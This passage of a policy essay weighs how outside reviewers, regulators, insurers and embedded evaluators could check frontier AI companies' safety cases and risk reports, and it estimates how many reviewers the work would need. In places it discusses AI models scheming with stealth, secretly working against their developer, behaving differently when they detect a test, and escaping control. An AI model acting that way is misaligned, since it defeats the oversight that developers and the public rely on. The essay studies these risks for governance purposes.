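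| Duration | What would make the safety case invalid | Some of the abilities it relies on being absent also make a product more useful, so developers are working to add them |

Some of these may be gaps in what DeepMind published rather than in what it knew. The reviewers couldn't tell, because they had no access to the company's internal documents. This is the main weakness of reviewing from outside. But the reviewers needed nobody's permission to publish, and other researchers can read the same safety case and disagree with the review.

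The evidence also had a gap. DeepMind assumed that people working under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. It labelled the support for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no worked example, only a short analogy with human employees.

They then looked for counterexamples and found software failures that caused large losses without requiring any stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders into the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

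The CrowdStrike example is stronger, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents, so they don't directly refute a claim about deliberate scheming. But they show that one bad change can get through ordinary controls and cause enormous damage, contrary to DeepMind's assumption. An AI that wanted to cause such damage might therefore need less skill than DeepMind assumed in its safety case.

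The team's method addressed a problem from earlier studies, in which two careful readers of the same safety case found mostly different faults. All six members first read the argument separately and noted their concerns. Later, two took one branch each, looked for defeaters at every step, and criticised each other's work. Two members also tried to calculate how strongly the evidence supported the claims. They found that the exercise made them think harder but the results were of little direct use.

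### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators who work with a company depend on its employees for explanations and hints about what to ask next. A dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely those employees can talk. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

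OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

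Outsiders can't settle who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. A company can have legitimate reasons to control who gives confidential data to an outside group, even a friendly one. But the dismissals could harm later reviews whichever account is true. An employee who isn't sure where the line is may now answer only an evaluator's questions and leave out a worrying result the evaluator didn't know to ask about.

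SB 53 protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to deal with it. The law doesn't include private evaluators such as METR in its list of people who can receive these reports.

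## What do the older regimes imply for AI risk analyses?

METR can criticise a risk report but can't reject it. Several proposals from 2026 would give the reviewers of AI companies more power, or at least more access. The older regimes suggest that each proposal's success would depend on who appoints and pays the reviewer, who can say no, and what happens if nobody answers.

Some of the most detailed proposals come from the companies under review. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself and points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race. Amodei agrees that self-regulation isn't enough. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) quotes his warning that a single defecting company could put the public at risk.

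### Government evaluation before release

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, should evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan (2026) reviewed the proposal clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Under the plan, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

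In the earlier example, reviewers who had time to read only 70 of 100 files let through 58% of the bad arguments instead of 40%. OpenAI's plan is weaker, because a developer could release a model even after CAISI had found the fault in its argument. The evaluation would then affect the developer only indirectly, through consequences such as bad publicity or a lawsuit. OpenAI would keep developers liable for severe harm, but Khan notes that the plan states this as a single principle and leaves others to work out the legal standard.

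OpenAI argues that the government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match. Khan replies that this is a reason for the government to evaluate models itself, whereas OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with the companies. A body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. Khan therefore wants public consultation and a stated reason for each change, which would also help outsiders see whether the standards are changing because the body has learned something or are just drifting.

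Anthropic's chief executive would give the government more power. In June, Amodei compared AI models to aeroplanes and argued that regulators should block or reverse the release of any that fail high safety standards. At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
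- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company, with roughly an employee's access.
- A speed limit would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, a much more capable model might have to wait before it could help to build its successors.
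- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable. As Stanton reports them, the principles don't settle who would pay for the tests or what would happen if the testers ran out of time.

They also seem to put the burden of proof on the government. HSE can refuse a safety case because the argument is deficient, but a regulator that can block only an "unacceptable risk" must first reach its own view of the risk. Such a regulator would have had to let through the risk report that METR reviewed in May, since METR accepted the report's conclusion, though not its evidence.

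Amodei also wants a defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Worrying about such decisions is reasonable, because an official who can block a model can use that power to punish a company or help its rival. Published reasons and a right of appeal would reduce the danger. But if only refused companies can appeal, reviewers again have a reason to accept a company's argument.

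Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

### Persuading a court first

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

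Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk. But the department would still have to make its own detailed case. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking the model.

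US merger review works similarly, since the agency has to win in court to stop a deal. If two bodies must agree to reject an argument, the system will miss more bad arguments than the first body would alone. Suppose developers release ten dangerous models. The department recognises six of them, which is the 40% miss rate from the earlier example, and persuades the court in half of those cases. The court blocks three models and the other seven stay in use, so the miss rate rises to 70%. A department that kept losing might also stop bringing difficult cases, as Masur argued the patent office did.

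The word "imminent" is another obstacle. A model that can help someone design a weapon may be dangerous for months before anyone tries to use it that way, and the best time to block it is during those months.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that an Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". One argument for involving a court is that a hostile administration would find judges harder to control than officials. Hashim, who is critical of the bill, describes it as the work of a company that a capricious executive branch has targeted, and praises its provisions on security, escaped models and automated research. But Congress could protect companies in other ways, such as letting the department block a model immediately and giving the developer a quick hearing afterwards.

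The draft would also override some state laws, including California's SB 53. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said this wording was "not precise enough" and would change. In his November essay, written six weeks after the leak, Amodei instead wrote that federal law should mainly be a floor that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

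### Private verifiers competing for business

Another group of proposals would leave most of the judging to private organisations. The state would set safety outcomes and license *independent verification organisations*, which would compete to certify developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several versions. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot in which the state can approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. A Californian bill that offered stronger legal protection failed this year.

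Supporters of private verifiers, such as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, argue that legislators and agencies understand AI less well than the companies do, and that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. They argue that private verifiers would be closer to the technology and that competition would push them to improve their standards.

However, competition pushes verifiers to offer what their customers want. Some developers will pay for a thorough review because they want to understand their risks, but those that just want a certificate will look for a quick one. Under most of these proposals, the developer would choose and pay the verifier, as manufacturers do with Europe's notified bodies. Licensing verifiers doesn't remove this conflict of interest. The auditors in Gujarat were certified, yet they reported most violations as legal until researchers changed who hired, paid and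 checked them.

Licensing at least lets the state set a minimum standard and expel the worst verifiers. Anthropic's draft bill has no licensing, so evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

The market for reviewing frontier models would also be very small. With five developers and five verifiers, the average verifier would have one client, and without that client it would lose all its income from these reviews. The state could instead assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. The verifiers would still be private organisations with technical expertise, but they would have less reason to please the developer.

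### Insurers who bear the loss

AI Frontiers favors requiring developers to buy liability insurance. The developer would still choose and pay the reviewer, but an insurer who believed an overoptimistic risk report would have to pay for the mistake. If the law allowed only insured models on the market, an insurer could block a release by refusing cover, and a developer whose insurer never answered couldn't release its model either.

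This incentive is the reverse of the one in the German banking study, where banks saved money by underestimating their risks. It should work well for harms that are fairly common and not too large, because insurers would see claims and adjust their prices.

Relying on insurers would work less well for catastrophes, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion, and a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million. It could therefore charge a premium many times its own expected loss that still covered only a small fraction of the expected damage. It would also have a 99% chance of getting through ten years without such a claim. During that time, it would look more profitable than a careful rival that had lost customers by charging more.

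Insurers may not want to cover AI risks either. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) urge governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding these risks from their policies. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm but doesn't think liability is enough without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees.

### Auditors with access to company secrets

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors check developers' safety claims using confidential information, such as training records and staff interviews. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second, which relies less on the company's own statements, is their near-term goal for the leading developers. Only the fourth would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, and nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth level.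 Even the best audit available today could therefore miss something a company deliberately hid.

Companies would often hire and pay these auditors. To limit the conflict of interest, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, use standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, like the board that oversees the accountants of US public companies.

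This last idea has some support from Gujarat, where surprise checks on the auditors were part of the reform that made them report honestly. It might also have helped in the Nimrod case, where the independent adviser signed off reports without reading them. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing.

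What the auditor has to check matters as much as who pays. Under OpenAI's June plan, an outside auditor would check every year whether a developer was following its own safety framework. Like the railway auditors whom Major Holden criticised, this auditor wouldn't have to judge whether the framework itself was any good. Khan adds that the audit wouldn't test whether the developer had redacted too much from its public reports, and suggests filing the full version with a regulator and letting someone else settle disputes over redactions.

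These auditors would publish an opinion, but none of them could stop a release. The company or the government would decide how to respond to the opinion.

### Evaluators inside the company

Leading AI companies have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic says it has signed. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

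Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewarded models for secretly working against the company, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

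Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This condition protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it could cause trouble because informal conversations are one of the main advantages of working inside a company. If an OpenAI employee mentioned a worrying result like the one from Boeing's simulator, and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but might not be able to report the result.

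The four organisations also have different relationships with OpenAI. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, though an organisation that might later sell itself to a developer has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with it.

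Amodei's outline would make embedded evaluators compulsory, so a company couldn't end the arrangement when it disliked the findings. The evaluators would still need someone to report their findings to. If a regulator could refuse a company's risk report, evaluators could give the regulator facts that the report left out.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who appoints the reviewer? | Who pays? | Who can say no? | What does silence mean? |
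|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan, June 2026 | The government, through CAISI | Probably taxpayers | Nobody | The developer may release |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | The developer, from self-certified evaluators | The developer may pay | A court, if the Commerce Department asks | The model stays in use |
| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | The government, directly or by licensing testers | Not settled | The government | Not settled |
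| Licensed verifiers | Usually the developer, from a licensed list | Usually the developer | The verifier can refuse a certificate | No certificate, which may not prevent release |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer chooses an insurer | The developer, through premiums | Insurers, by refusing cover | No release, if the law requires cover first |
| Auditors with deep access | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Nobody, unless a regulator acts on the audit | The developer may release |
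| Embedded evaluators today | The developer | Varies; METR takes no payment from AI companies | The developer | The developer may release |

Few of these arrangements would let an independent reviewer refuse an argument because it is poor, as HSE can. A legislator could combine them, for example by using embedded evaluators to gather facts and a government body to decide.

### How many reviewers would it take?

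The answer is small compared with many older regimes. As an illustration, suppose that five developers each write four risk reports a year, and that each report covers three risk areas, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If each area takes four person-months to review, the work adds up to

5 developers × 4 reports × 3 areas × 4 person-months = 240 person-months a year

or 20 full-time reviewers. Four person-months is roughly what six outsiders spent on Google DeepMind's safety case. Reviews with more access have taken longer:

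| Review used as the guide | Person-months per area | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review of DeepMind's safety case | 4 | 20 |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | About 6 | About 31 |
| Apollo's work at OpenAI | Up to 24 | Up to 120 |

The last figure is probably too high for routine reviews, because Apollo's project is a pilot covering several questions and later reviewers could focus on what had changed. But the estimates leave out managers, holidays and second opinions. A biologist also can't easily stand in for a security expert, so a team of 20 would have only about seven people for each area.

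Finding reviewers would probably be harder than paying them. METR has only about 35 employees, and the developers compete for the same experts. At an assumed $500,000 a year for each reviewer, including overheads, 20 reviewers would cost $10 million a year and 120 would cost $60 million. The FDA expected to spend $680 million on reviewing drugs in 2008. Khan suggests that with roughly five frontier companies to assess, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

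Deadlines could require far more people at once. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research aimed at improving future models, according to Stanton. Finishing a four-person-month review in that time would take about nine people working at once. Covering three risk areas for one model from one company would take about 26, more than the whole team of 20. If the law gave reviewers two weeks and treated silence as approval, many reviews would end unfinished. The patent evidence suggests that rushed reviewers would also be more lenient in the reviews they did finish.

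### What would a second reviewer add?

Suppose that a developer needs two reviewers to accept its argument. In the earlier example, the first reviewer accepts 8 bad arguments and 72 good ones. A second reviewer with the same error rates then reads those 80. If the two make their mistakes independently, the second accepts 40% of the 8 bad arguments and 90% of the 72 good ones:

bad share = 3.2 / (3.2 + 64.8) = 4.7%

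The share of accepted arguments that are bad therefore falls from 10% to about 5%, but the reviewers also reject about seven more good arguments. Staff costs rise by about 80%, from 20 reviewers to 36, rather than doubling, because the second reviewer reads only the arguments the first accepted.

The gain from a second reviewer shrinks if the two reviewers share blind spots. Suppose that half of the 8 bad arguments contain a fault that neither reviewer would notice. The second reviewer accepts all 4 of those and 40% of the other 4, or 5.6 in total, and the share of accepted arguments that are bad is about 8%. If the second reviewer misses everything that the first missed but still rejects one good argument in ten, that share rises to 11%, which is higher than with no second reviewer.

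It therefore helps to choose reviewers who are likely to make different mistakes. One could work inside the company while another sees only the documents, or they could differ in training and sources of income. Two former employees of the same developer would be a poor pair, as would two copies of the same AI model.

Approval must also depend on both reviewers accepting the argument. If a developer could take a rejected argument to a second verifier and needed only one acceptance, the bad share would rise to about 14%, as in the earlier example of resubmission. A market of competing verifiers could easily end up working this way by accident.

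### Where the comparison weakens

An oil platform changes slowly, so its safety case can remain useful for years. AI companies replace their models within months and adjust them in between. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to expire automatically when their main assumptions stop being true. If a developer reports every three months and each review takes six weeks, every verdict will be up to date for only about six weeks before the next report replaces the one it judged.

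Offshore reviewers have also learned from decades of fires, leaks and blowouts. AI has a much shorter history of failures, and the models involved soon become obsolete. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or an AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI's plan would still make CAISI evaluate both.

The tests themselves may be less reliable for AI than in the older regimes. A fire wall resists a furnace in the same way whether or not an inspector is present, but a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently in ordinary use. Cotra adds that when companies report their models' scores on tests of good behaviour, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Reviewers therefore need evidence from training and from real use, such as the records that OpenAI has agreed to show Apollo.

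Oil companies, like AI companies, know more than their regulators. But an engineer who moves from an oil company to HSE can rely on a large body of published science, whereas a few competing companies hold much of the best evidence about AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November assessment.

There is also no agreed standard for how safe a model must be. The ALARP test is vague, but courts and engineers have had decades to work out what it means. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most developers' policies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say. Several developers also measure their risks relative to competitors' models, which could cause the kind of drift that occurred with metal hips. If each company may release a model slightly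 more dangerous than its rivals', every release raises the level of risk that the next company can compare itself to.

Feakins and colleagues also see a difference in timing. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case early and use it to shape the design. Most proposed safety cases for AI instead start once the model exists and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. In their comparison, an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the argument. If they are right, copying only the final document would lose much of the benefit operators got from preparing it. Amodei's proposal to assess risks when training begins would start the argument earlier, though probably not as early as the design stage.

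AI reviewers have an easier job in one respect than reviewers of oil platforms, who can't burn a duplicate platform to see how fire affects it. A copy of a model is identical to the original, so a reviewer with access can repeat the developer's tests or try new ones.

### Publish the evidence first, or start reviewing now?

Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, and she thinks much of the talk about auditing AI companies is premature. An auditor needs a precise claim and an accepted way to test it. But no company has published claims that cover all the important questions about loss of control, and scientists have no settled methods for answering them.

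Publication would help companies learn about each other's safety work, which a confidential audit can't do. They mostly learn about it from public documents, since private sharing between competitors has proved very difficult. Scientists outside the industry could also help write the standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from faster progress, so they might balance safety and speed differently.

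The history of safety cases supports part of this argument. Reviewers who approve vague claims produce "paper safety", and an official certificate could make a weak argument look stronger than it is. Feakins and colleagues describe a related criticism by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence because writing a case for safety harms their thinking.

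Brundage and colleagues take the opposite view about timing. They say the lack of outside scrutiny is becoming untenable as AI spreads, and that publication can't replace auditing because some of the evidence is legitimately confidential. A description of how a model could help to make a biological weapon is one example. Reviewing can also produce evidence, since a company has less reason to collect better evidence if no reviewer asks for it. HSE's assessors sent hundreds of objections to operators during the first round of offshore safety cases, and METR's criticism of a staff survey led Anthropic to plan changes to its report.

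Khan warns that Congress could override state laws immediately, while CAISI might need years to develop its tests. In the meantime, developers would be free of the old rules and not yet subject to working new ones.

Cotra's objection applies more to accepting an argument than to refusing one. METR could find clear faults in Anthropic's staff survey without any settled science of AI risk. Confirming that a powerful model is safe would require much more of that science. So governments could already let reviewers send back arguments with clear faults, but give no legal protection to the ones that pass.
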